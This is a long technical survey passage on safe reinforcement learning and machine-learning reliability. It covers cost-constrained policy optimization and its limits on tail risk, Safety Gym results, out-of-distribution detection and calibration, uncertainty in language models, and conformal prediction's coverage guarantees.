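The multiplier λ responds only to the average cost. The policy with the rare disaster has a mean cost of 1, which exactly meets a limit of 1, so λ does not change. In 100,000 episodes, this policy causes about 100 disasters that cost 1,000 each. The worst 1 percent of episodes consists of those disasters and about 900 episodes that cost nothing, so the CVaR (the average cost over that worst fraction) is about 100. A policy that costs 1 in every episode has a CVaR of 1, but the Lagrangian penalizes both policies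 equally because their mean costs are the same.

### What constrained policy optimization guarantees

With the multiplier rule, a policy may exceed the cost limit many times before training stabilizes. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to keep the cost near the limit throughout training. At each update, CPO considers only policies that are close to the current one and have an estimated cost within the limit, and looks for the one with the highest estimated reward. It computes the multiplier from scratch each time.

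The estimates come from episodes run under the current policy, so they become less accurate as the new policy leads the agent into different states. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting error:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest average Kullback–Leibler divergence permitted between the two policies, and ε is the largest difference in any state between the expected future cost of the new policy's actions and that of the old policy's. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out once ε exceeds about 0.07. The bound shows that sufficiently small updates are safe on average, but it gives no useful figure for updates as large as δ = 0.01 allows.

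The working version of CPO adds further approximations, and when no allowed update would meet the limit, it makes an update that only reduces cost. In simulated tasks, such as running in a circle without leaving a safe zone, CPO kept the average cost close to the limit, while the multiplier method often overshot or undershot it.

Achiam and colleagues call their result a bound on "worst-case constraint violation", and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still describes CPO in similar terms. Here, "worst-case" refers to the error from a single policy update. The bound is on an average over episodes, so a policy that causes a disaster once in every thousand episodes can satisfy the guarantee throughout training.

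### Policy gradients for CVaR

Aviv Tamar, Yonatan Glassner and Shie Mannor published a method in 2015 that optimizes CVaR directly. The agent runs a batch of episodes, sorts them by total cost and keeps only the worst fraction. It then changes the policy to make those episodes less likely, weighting each in proportion to how far its cost exceeds the cutoff for that fraction. Yinlam Chow, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and colleagues put CVaR into the constraint instead. Their algorithm adjusts the policy, the multiplier and the threshold in the CVaR formula together, at different speeds.

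A limit of 1 on the CVaR over the worst 1 percent would require the disaster rate in the example to fall from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. But the agent can learn only from disasters in its own batches, and at a rate of one in 1,000, about 90 percent of batches of 100 episodes contain none.

### Safety Gym

By 2019 researchers were testing constrained methods on different tasks with different measures, which made the results hard to compare. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced a common suite, Safety Gym, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its 18 simulated environments combine three robots, three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button, pushing a box) and two densities of obstacles. The obstacles include danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects, and their layout changes in every episode so that an agent cannot memorize a safe route. By default, each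 time step with unsafe contact has a cost of 1.

Ray and colleagues compared two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with versions that add a multiplier, and with CPO. The figures below are averages over all 18 environments, relative to plain PPO:

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
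| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The multiplier removed about 98 percent of the excess cost, but also at least two thirds of the reward. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) kept more of the reward but left more than half of the excess cost. OpenAI said the CPO result overturned an earlier one.

Safety Gym made it standard to measure constraint violations, but all three of its measures are averages. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that a training run with large swings in cost could have the same cost rate as a steady one. The default costs also don't depend on severity, so brushing a vase incurs the same cost as driving into a danger zone. A high-cost episode in Safety Gym is therefore one with many small violations, which makes it a poor model of a single catastrophe.

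Most of the safe reinforcement learning studies reviewed in *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) tested their methods in simulated environments. The review covered 383 papers on AI safety, mostly peer-reviewed, from a search that ended in November 2023. Safe reinforcement learning formed one of four clusters of terms in the papers' titles and abstracts.

### Measuring and modeling the cost tail

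Extreme value theory offers a way to model costs that are too rare to count. For many distributions, the amount x by which a loss exceeds a high threshold follows an approximately generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The parameter σ sets the scale, and ξ determines how slowly the tail decays. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fits this curve to costs above the mean, takes a high quantile of the excess, and requires the mean plus that quantile to stay below the limit. Its algorithm also replays extreme experiences more often, so the agent learns more from each one.

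Gao and colleagues reported zero constraint violations throughout training on tasks where the initial policy was already within the limit, with rewards comparable to CPO's. However, their curves plot average cost against a limit of 25, so individual episodes may have exceeded the limit even though the average stayed below it. Their main theorem likewise gives a guarantee only for expected cost. The theory behind the Pareto curve requires a high threshold, but they used the mean, which is low, and the main experiments fitted the curve to only 20 samples. They did show that the curve matched their cost data better than a bell curve.

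Schwarzer and Niekum point to two other uses of extreme value theory in reinforcement learning: modeling returns for cautious control and estimating the CVaR of total cost during training. All three methods model the tail of the outcomes already observed for a policy, and none forecasts the policy's worst performance on new tasks.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured tail costs in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. They set a cost limit of 25 and ran 100 test episodes for each trained policy. On three navigation tasks, five standard algorithms had a CVaR, the mean cost over the worst 10 percent of episodes, of between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average. The clearest case of a high tail cost despite an average within the limit was CPO on the PointGoal1 task, with a mean cost of 19 and a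 CVaR of 139.

They then tried four stricter kinds of constraint in 38 training runs on two of the navigation tasks. One gave the agent a running count of its remaining cost budget, and another estimated the cost tail separately for every state and action. The reward collapsed before the tail came within the limit. Results were much better on four tasks in which simulated robots had to run without breaking a speed limit. An algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, OQ-SAC, met the CVaR limit in every training run on three of the four:

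| OQ-SAC on | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 0 | 0 |
| Hopper (running) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | 20 | 204 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | 99 | 397 |

A version of OQ-SAC that penalized mean cost instead of CVaR also passed on HalfCheetah and Hopper, so those tasks did not require a tail-sensitive objective. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when the agent can often complete episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On PointButton1, only 7 percent of OQ-SAC's episodes were safe. Tetteh and Fleming caution that the type of task may explain the difference, since every success came from a running task and every failure from a navigation task.

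Even this test is lenient by the standards of safety engineering. The policy that has a disaster costing 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000 would pass, because its CVaR over the worst 10 percent of episodes is only 10. A CVaR criterion protects against rare disasters only if the fraction of worst episodes it averages over is about as small as the probability of a disaster, or if its limit is strict enough to compensate for a larger fraction.

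### Cost constraints in language-model training

Juntao Dai and colleagues at Peking University applied the constrained framework to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between responses. Annotators judged separately which of two responses was more helpful and which was more harmful. The researchers used these judgments to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, in which a positive score means harmful and a negative one means safe. They then trained the language model to maximize the average reward, using a multiplier to push the average cost below a limit.

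Dai and colleagues applied the constraint to the average harm score because nobody can check every response, though ideally each response would have to satisfy it. With an average, low scores on some prompts can offset a high score on another. If 999 responses score −1 and one scores 900, the average is about −0.1, so the model meets a limit of zero despite one extremely harmful response.

In 2024 Xiyue Peng and colleagues used the term "safety compensation" for the problem that, under a constraint on average safety, excessive caution on one prompt can offset harm on another. They replaced the average with a constraint on each prompt. To reduce toxic text, Sapana Chaudhary and colleagues applied CVaR to language-model training the same year, concentrating on the prompts with the worst outcomes. Both approaches still depend on which prompts the developers collect and on how accurately a model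 scores the responses.

### Who names the hazard

The main objection to constrained reinforcement learning is that somebody has to identify a hazard and find a way to measure it before training begins. An agent with a cost only for collisions, for example, has no incentive to avoid starting a fire. Ray and colleagues reported the criticism that constraints merely move the alignment problem from the reward function to the cost function.

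They replied that developers can learn cost functions from human judgments, just as they learn rewards. A separate cost function may also be easier to reuse, because a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. Safe RLHF later showed that learned costs can work in language-model training. With learned costs, the designer doesn't have to write a formula for harm, but annotators can judge only the outcomes they are shown. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, argue that some rare and severe events surprise people even in an unchanging world, because people believe them impossible and overestimate the rewards involved. Annotators who make these mistakes would train the cost model to make them too.

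In shielding, a separate component checks each action the learned policy proposes and blocks or replaces any that could break a safety rule. Achiam and colleagues mention a related design for self-driving cars, in which a neural network learns what the car should try to do and a conventional planner chooses the path and enforces the safety constraints. A shield can prevent an accident that never occurred in training if a rule covers it, which no method based on sampled costs can do. But the designer has to write that rule, and the shield needs a model of the world accurate enough to predict when an action would break it.

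Conservative exploration comes closest to working without a list of hazards. In a version that Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed in 2012, the agent enters only states from which it can return, so every mistake is reversible. Ray and colleagues objected that this also rules out good actions that are irreversible. The method can also miss harm. A robot arm that injures a worker can move back to its starting position, so if the agent's description of the world leaves out the worker, it will count the injury as reversible.

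## Distribution shift, uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection since 2000

A system may be able to detect that conditions in use differ from those in training, even when nobody has identified the hazard in advance. If designers can measure the difference, they can correct for it. Otherwise the system has to detect unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person.

### Importance weighting and missing data

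In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira, a Japanese statistician, analyzed covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to any given input stays the same. Let p(x) be the density of inputs in training, meaning how often inputs near x occur, and let q(x) be their density in use. Weighting each training example by the ratio of the two densities turns an average over training conditions into an average over conditions of use:

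E_q[ℓ(h; Z)] = E_p[w(X) × ℓ(h; Z)], with w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

In the earlier example, the diagnostic model has error rates of 1 percent on common cases and 30 percent on rare ones, and the share of rare cases rises from 1 percent in training to 20 percent in the hospital. Each rare case therefore gets a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20, and each common case gets a weight of 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. The weighted error rate on the training data is (0.99 × 0.81 × 0.01) + (0.01 × 20 × 0.30), or about 6.8 percent, the same as the error rate in the hospital.

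The estimate now depends heavily on a few examples. By a common rule of thumb, 10,000 examples with these weights are worth about 2,150 unweighted ones. Shimodaira showed that full weighting is best when data are unlimited and the model cannot represent the truth exactly. In smaller samples, raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 can give better predictions.

Importance weighting fails where p(x) is zero and q(x) is not, because the ratio is infinite and there is no training example to weight. Suppose 5 percent of the hospital's patients have a disease that never occurs in the training data. Errors on these patients could add anywhere from 0 to 5 percentage points to the error rate, but the weighted estimate would be the same. Even where data exist, weights often do not change what a large network learns, so importance weighting is more dependable for estimating such a network's loss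 than for reducing it.

### Declining to answer

In 1957, C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, derived the best rule for when a system should reject a case instead of answering, and analyzed the rule's trade-offs in 1970. The rule assigns a loss of 1 to an error and a loss of d to a rejection, such as referring a patient to a specialist. If the most likely answer has probability p, giving it has an average loss of 1 − p, so the system should reject the case whenever p is below 1 − d. The threshold is 95 percent when a misdiagnosis is 20 times as bad as a referral, and 99.9 percent when it is 1,000 times as bad.

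Chow's rule takes severity into account, but it requires correct probabilities. A neural network classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues at Cornell University found that modern networks were often overconfident. They measured this with expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

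ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − confidence|

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by one number T before the softmax. The designer picks the T that makes the correct answers in a held-out dataset most probable. For scores of 4, 1 and 0, the top class has a probability of 94 percent at T = 1 and 74 percent at T = 2. This doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. The National Academies committee noted that such methods need very little data and can readjust during operation if the correct answers become known quickly. A self-driving car, for example, can check within seconds where a pedestrian went.

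Calibration is also an average over predictions. If a model makes 10,000 predictions with 99 percent confidence and 100 are wrong, its calibration error is zero, even if the errors are the only 100 cases in which a pedestrian crossed at night. A system that accepts predictions above 95 percent confidence would accept all 100 errors.

Deep ensembles, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, use disagreement as a further signal. The designer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. The uncertainty of the average, measured as entropy, splits into two parts:

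total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the members + disagreement between them

If two networks both give "cat" and "dog" 50 percent each, the total uncertainty is one bit and none of it comes from disagreement, which suggests that the picture is ambiguous. If one network gives "cat" 99 percent and the other gives "dog" 99 percent, the total is still one bit, but 0.92 of it comes from disagreement, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

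### Detectors and two disappointments

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the standard baseline for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in 2016. It takes an ordinary classifier, computes the largest softmax probability for each new input, and flags the input if that probability falls below a threshold. A popular alternative from 2018 uses the activations in the network's last hidden layer, called features. It finds the mean feature vector μ for each class and the covariance Σ of the features, then measures the Mahalanobis distance from the new input's features f(x) to the nearest mean:

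distance = minimum over classes of (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

Researchers compare detectors by two numbers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen novel one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR@95 is the share of novel inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones.

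Another idea, which goes back at least to Christopher Bishop in 1994, was to train a generative model of the inputs and reject any input assigned a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods for images. They trained it on one image dataset and measured bits per dimension (fewer bits mean a higher likelihood) on others.

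| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The model assigned higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images in both cases. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, and each bit is a factor of two in likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with two other kinds of generative model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to images of animals and vehicles.

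They traced the effect partly to the statistics of the images. A bell curve in 3,072 dimensions shows how this can happen. Its density is highest at the center, but almost every draw lies about 55 standard deviations away because small deviations add up over so many dimensions. A point at the center therefore has a higher likelihood than any real sample, even though it resembles none of them.

Uncertainty estimates were also disappointing. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared plain softmax probabilities, temperature scaling, ensembles of 10 networks and several approximate Bayesian methods on images, text and online advertising data. The main image tests applied 16 types of distortion, each at five levels of intensity, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

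Accuracy and calibration deteriorated as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling gave a low calibration error on ordinary test images, but the error rose sharply under strong distortion. Ensembles performed best on the distorted images, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help. On handwritten digits, one Bayesian method had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test data but the best probability estimates under heavy shift, so selecting by average test accuracy would have ruled it out. Most methods also gave confident answers to images that contained no digits.

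Ovadia and colleagues also pointed out weaknesses in the measures. A model that ignores its input and always reports the overall frequency of each class is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a standard squared-error measure of probability forecasts, is insensitive to the probabilities of infrequent events.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a detector flags 95 percent of novel inputs and 5 percent of familiar ones. If the scores for both kinds of input follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.99, which would be an excellent benchmark result. If one input in 10,000 is novel, a million inputs include 100 novel ones, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 familiar inputs, so only about 0.2 percent of its 50,090 alarms are true.

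| Share of inputs that are novel | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.19% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% |

AUROC and FPR@95 are the same in every row because neither depends on how common novel inputs are. When one input in 10,000 is novel, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to less than 0.01 percent for half of the alarms to be true.

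The detector may still be worth having, because only about one in 190,000 of the inputs it lets through is novel, a nineteenfold reduction. Whether this justifies interrupting 5 percent of normal operation depends on the response each alarm requires. A car could slow down slightly at every alarm, but it could not make an emergency stop each time. A person who reviews 500 false alarms for every true one may stop paying attention.

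### What theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) whether any algorithm could learn to detect out-of-distribution data from in-distribution data alone. Their journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), gives impossibility theorems for both error rates and AUROC.

When some novel inputs look exactly like familiar ones, a system should accept the inputs it cannot tell apart if novel inputs are rare, and reject them if most inputs are novel. A learner that sees only familiar data cannot tell which situation it will face, so no single rule comes close to the best error rate in both.

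Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable for a broad class of models of limited flexibility, even when novel inputs do not overlap with familiar ones. A finite sample always leaves gaps, and the novel inputs could lie in any of them. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but the number of possible small color images, each with 3,072 values at 256 levels, is about 7,400 digits long. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. They also proved that detection is learnable under narrower conditions, such as when novel images differ clearly from the training data in both content and style.

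Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that OOD detection is learnable in more cases if no single sample size has to work for all of them. Suppose that novel inputs always lie more than a distance τ from familiar ones. A detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and it raises fewer false alarms as the training data grow, but the amount of data it needs can't be known in advance unless the familiar region has a known maximum size. They also proved that detection can fail if novel and familiar inputs merely don't overlap, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They suggested that practical detectors may succeed because benchmarks have convenient properties and supply "average-case" samples.

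### The wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argued that the design of common detectors is flawed. Softmax methods measure the classifier's uncertainty about which known label to assign, and feature methods measure whether an input produces unusual features. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

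A classifier can separate cats from trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 percent accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. Softmax methods also made the opposite error, flagging as novel ordinary ImageNet photographs that contained several objects. Across 14 ImageNet models, these methods let through an average of more than 60 percent of novel images at the FPR@95 threshold.

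They also examined the usual remedies:

- Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of outside images. It improved detection on most benchmarks but lowered accuracy on shifted versions of familiar images by more than 10 percent.
- An extra "novel" class works only for novelties similar to its training examples. After training on cups and skyscrapers, the class caught bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
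- Bayesian uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, so in their experiment more data made detection worse.
- Larger models help slowly. For the largest one they tested, the best possible AUROC on a hard benchmark was still more than 5 points short of perfect.

Li and colleagues call this last shortfall "irreducible", which is slightly too strong, because they estimated it with a linear classifier trained on both familiar and novel features. A more flexible classifier might separate the two better. But real detectors, which have no novel examples to learn from, did worse than the linear classifier.

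The probability that an input x is novel depends on the ratio of its density among novel inputs to its density among familiar ones. This is the ratio in Shimodaira's formula, and a designer cannot calculate it without some information about the novel inputs. A better generative model is therefore not necessarily a better detector, because it supplies only one of the two densities.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) replied that the benchmarks are partly to blame. The "novel" set in one widely used test included a class from the training data, and correcting this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper nevertheless describes its finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues, because it also measured a gap between ordinary detectors and an ideal one with access to novel data.

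A designer might also argue that a safety system should warn of errors rather than novelty, since a car that brakes correctly for an animal it has never seen doesn't need an alarm. The system could then rely on uncertainty about the label, as Chow's rule does. That uncertainty is little help when the input belongs to no known class, because every label is then wrong and the classifier may still be confident.

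Later experiments support the view that detection success depends on the kind of novelty. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested detectors on eight datasets that each cover a single domain. At the usual FPR@95 threshold, one detector missed 1.09 percent of inputs from other domains but 81.21 percent of inputs from new classes in the same domain. The paper calls detecting new classes within a domain a largely unsolved problem and notes that standard benchmarks underrepresent it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network and found that, on average, detection first improved and then worsened as ordinary accuracy rose. Developers who select the most accurate model may therefore get one that is worse at detecting novelty.

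### Uncertainty and abstention in language models

Language models assign probabilities to text, so raw likelihood is an obvious score for novelty, but it has the weakness that Nalisnick and colleagues found. One method described in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) compares a text's likelihood under a model fine-tuned on familiar text with its likelihood under the original pre-trained model. This approximates the density ratio by using the broad pre-training data to represent unfamiliar text. *AP-OOD* (2026) instead scores the model's internal representations. On text summarization, its AUROC averaged 96.4 percent over four test settings, and its FPR@95 ranged from about 3 to 30 percent.

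Methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs may also help detect hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, even though these can occur in answers to familiar questions. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapts two feature-based detectors for this purpose and reports strong performance on reasoning tasks.

A probability alone does not show whether an outcome is random or the model has not learned it. A model may give "heads" 50 percent because a coin is fair, or give one of two dates 50 percent because it has not learned which is right. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) separates these cases by training a model to predict two answers to the same question, showing it the first before it predicts the second. If the model sees one toss of a fair coin, its prediction for the next stays at 50 percent, but if it sees the correct date, its second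 prediction rises to nearly 100 percent. The size of the change measures what the model had not learned. The method's guarantee requires the model to be calibrated on pairs of answers, and this calibration, like the ordinary kind, may not hold under distribution shift.

A language model's stated uncertainty can be measured separately from the probabilities it assigns to its answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) measured stated uncertainty by comparing answers from GPT-3 and InstructGPT models with 16 reference sentences such as "It is impossible to know." OpenAI reported the same year that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pre-training, but less so after the further training that turned it into an assistant.

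Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that common benchmarks lead models to guess, because "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer. They proposed stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for an error. At a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses three points, so, as in Chow's rule, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

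### How closely the tests resemble deployment

Most OOD benchmarks combine two existing datasets, such as one of animals and one of house numbers, with many examples of each. Rare, severe events in deployment differ from these examples in frequency, kind and consequences. They may also closely resemble familiar inputs, as a pedestrian pushing a bicycle resembles both a pedestrian and a cyclist.

A novelty score also doesn't measure danger. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that detectors trained on CIFAR-10 could separate many kinds of unfamiliar image from familiar ones but could not reliably tell the unfamiliar kinds apart. Images altered to fool a classifier got lower novelty scores than pictures of butterflies, so an operator who investigated the highest scores first would check the butterflies before the altered images.

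Some tests use natural shifts. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) used weather prediction data, and the WILDS benchmark includes shifts between places such as hospitals. These shifts are closer to deployment conditions than artificial blur is, but they are still common enough to fill a dataset. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous events, a tester needs about 3,000 independent examples of such events, and the detector must catch them all (the 3/n rule).

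Training on labeled novelties doesn't avoid this shortage. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that supervised detectors tend to perform better than others but need complete and accurately labeled data. The National Academies committee listed estimating how many kinds of object are missing from a training set as an open problem. It also distinguished robustness (performing well under slightly abnormal conditions) from resilience (performing or recovering under unexpected ones), and judged that machine learning researchers had largely not addressed resilience.

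Flagging an unfamiliar or uncertain input is useful only if the system can respond safely. Chow's rule assumes a fixed penalty for rejecting a case, which is reasonable when a clerk can read an address that the machine couldn't, but not when a car has a second to react. In the Tempe crash, the Uber vehicle's software labeled the pedestrian an "unknown object", but the vehicle did not brake in time.

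## Conformal prediction and the limits of its guarantee

A system that is unsure of an answer can return several labels instead of picking one or refusing the case. For example, a car that cannot tell a pedestrian from a cyclist could brake for either. Conformal prediction builds such sets of labels so that they contain the correct label at a rate the user chooses, called the coverage (say, 95 percent). This guarantee holds for any model, data distribution and sample size, provided that new cases come from the same source as the cases used to calibrate the method.

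### Origins and adoption

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) traces the method to Vladimir Vovk, who studied in Moscow under Andrey Kolmogorov. Vovk's early research was on randomness in finite sequences, where an item counts as atypical if a short computer program can single it out. Between 1996 and 1999, Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik turned this idea into a method of prediction. In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, a version that requires much less computation. Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal prediction" a year later, while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005) with Vovk and Gammerman.

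Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman brought the method to American statisticians about a decade later, and machine learning researchers adopted it widely after 2019. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) attribute its appeal to how hard it is to analyze modern learning algorithms directly. Conformal prediction can be applied to a trained network, however complicated, and about 1,000 extra labeled cases are enough for most purposes. The *Washington Post* used it to estimate uncounted votes in the 2020 presidential election. As of late 2022, there had been early experiments in hospitals but no real deployments.

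### The algorithm and its proof

Split conformal prediction requires a trained model and a calibration set of n labeled cases not used in training. The user chooses an error rate α, such as 0.05.

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits input x badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to y.
2. Compute the score of the correct label for each calibration case.
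3. Sort the n scores and find the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new input x, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a diagnostic model has nine calibration cases, each scored as one minus the probability the model gave the correct diagnosis. The scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.34, 0.61 and 0.87. For 80 percent coverage, the threshold is the eighth-smallest score, 0.61, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. For a new patient, the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.50, bronchitis 0.41 and asthma 0.09. Their scores are 0.50, 0.59 and 0.91, so the method returns pneumonia and bronchitis, which fall below the threshold.

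The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. If the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the score of the new case's correct label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The set contains the correct label exactly when that rank is k or lower, so

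P(set contains the correct label) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, and ties can only raise it. In the example, coverage is exactly 8/10.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. A bad model gives correct labels high nonconformity scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. Coverage is therefore not evidence that the sets are useful, since a method that always returned every label would have perfect coverage.

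### What the average hides

The probability in the proof is an average over new cases, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Sets that cover 95 percent of cases in nine tenths of the population and 45 percent in the remaining tenth have a marginal coverage of

(0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.45) = 0.90

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. These ranges could be right for 95 percent of all patients and wrong for every patient under 25.

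A common score for building the sets is one minus the model's probability for the correct label. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, this score gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups more often than necessary. An alternative score adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely label down to the correct one. This usually spreads the errors more evenly, but it doesn't guarantee the target coverage within any group.

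The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90 percent, true coverage typically lies between 88 and 92 percent, depending on which cases the user drew. Coverage counts every miss equally, however severe.

### Why coverage for every input is impossible

A patient would prefer conditional coverage, which is coverage of at least 1 − α for each particular input x. Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) and related work by Lei and Wasserman proved that no method can usefully provide this for all distributions. A method that did so for all distributions would have to give numerical prediction intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input that has no chance of recurring exactly. For classification, it would have to include each label, right or wrong, with probability at least 1 − α. With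 1,000 labels and α = 0.05, the prediction set would contain at least 950 labels on average.

This is because, when inputs vary continuously, no earlier case has exactly the same input as the new one. Two distributions can agree everywhere except in a tiny region around that input, where their answers differ completely. Data with no case from that region cannot show which distribution is true, so the method has to allow for both answers and, by the same argument, every other answer.

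Barber and colleagues examined a weaker goal, coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. An overall error rate of at most αδ achieves this, because even if every error falls in one group of share δ, the error rate in that group is at most αδ/δ = α. For 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, the overall target is therefore 99.5 percent, which usually means much wider intervals. For groups as small as one person in 1,000, the target rises to 99.995 percent. Barber and colleagues proved that, for continuous inputs, no distribution-free method can do essentially better.

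Coverage within groups is easier to guarantee if the designer limits which groups count. For instance, the designer could require coverage only among patients within some distance of a given patient. Barber and colleagues showed that this helps when the data are plentiful relative to the complexity of the groups. With 1,000 cases and inputs of 3,072 continuous numbers, as many as in a small color image, even groups defined by distance are too complex.

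### Rare errors and the size of the calibration set

With the nine calibration cases above, 95 percent coverage would require the tenth smallest of nine scores. No such score exists, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and returns every label. This happens whenever α is below 1/(n + 1).

| Target error rate | Fewest cases for a finite threshold | Fewest cases for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
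| 1 in 10 | 9 | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 19 | 59 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | About 3 million |

The values in the last column are larger because conformal coverage is an average over calibration sets. With 999 calibration cases and a target error rate of one in 1,000, the threshold is the largest calibration score, and the true error rate exceeds the target in about 37 percent of calibration sets. No calibration case lies above the threshold, so the evidence is the same as that from 999 tests without a failure, and the 3/n rule applies. Samuel Wilks published the underlying mathematics in 1941, and Wald extended it in 1943. Nuclear engineers still use Wilks's figure of 59 when they choose how many reactor simulations to run.

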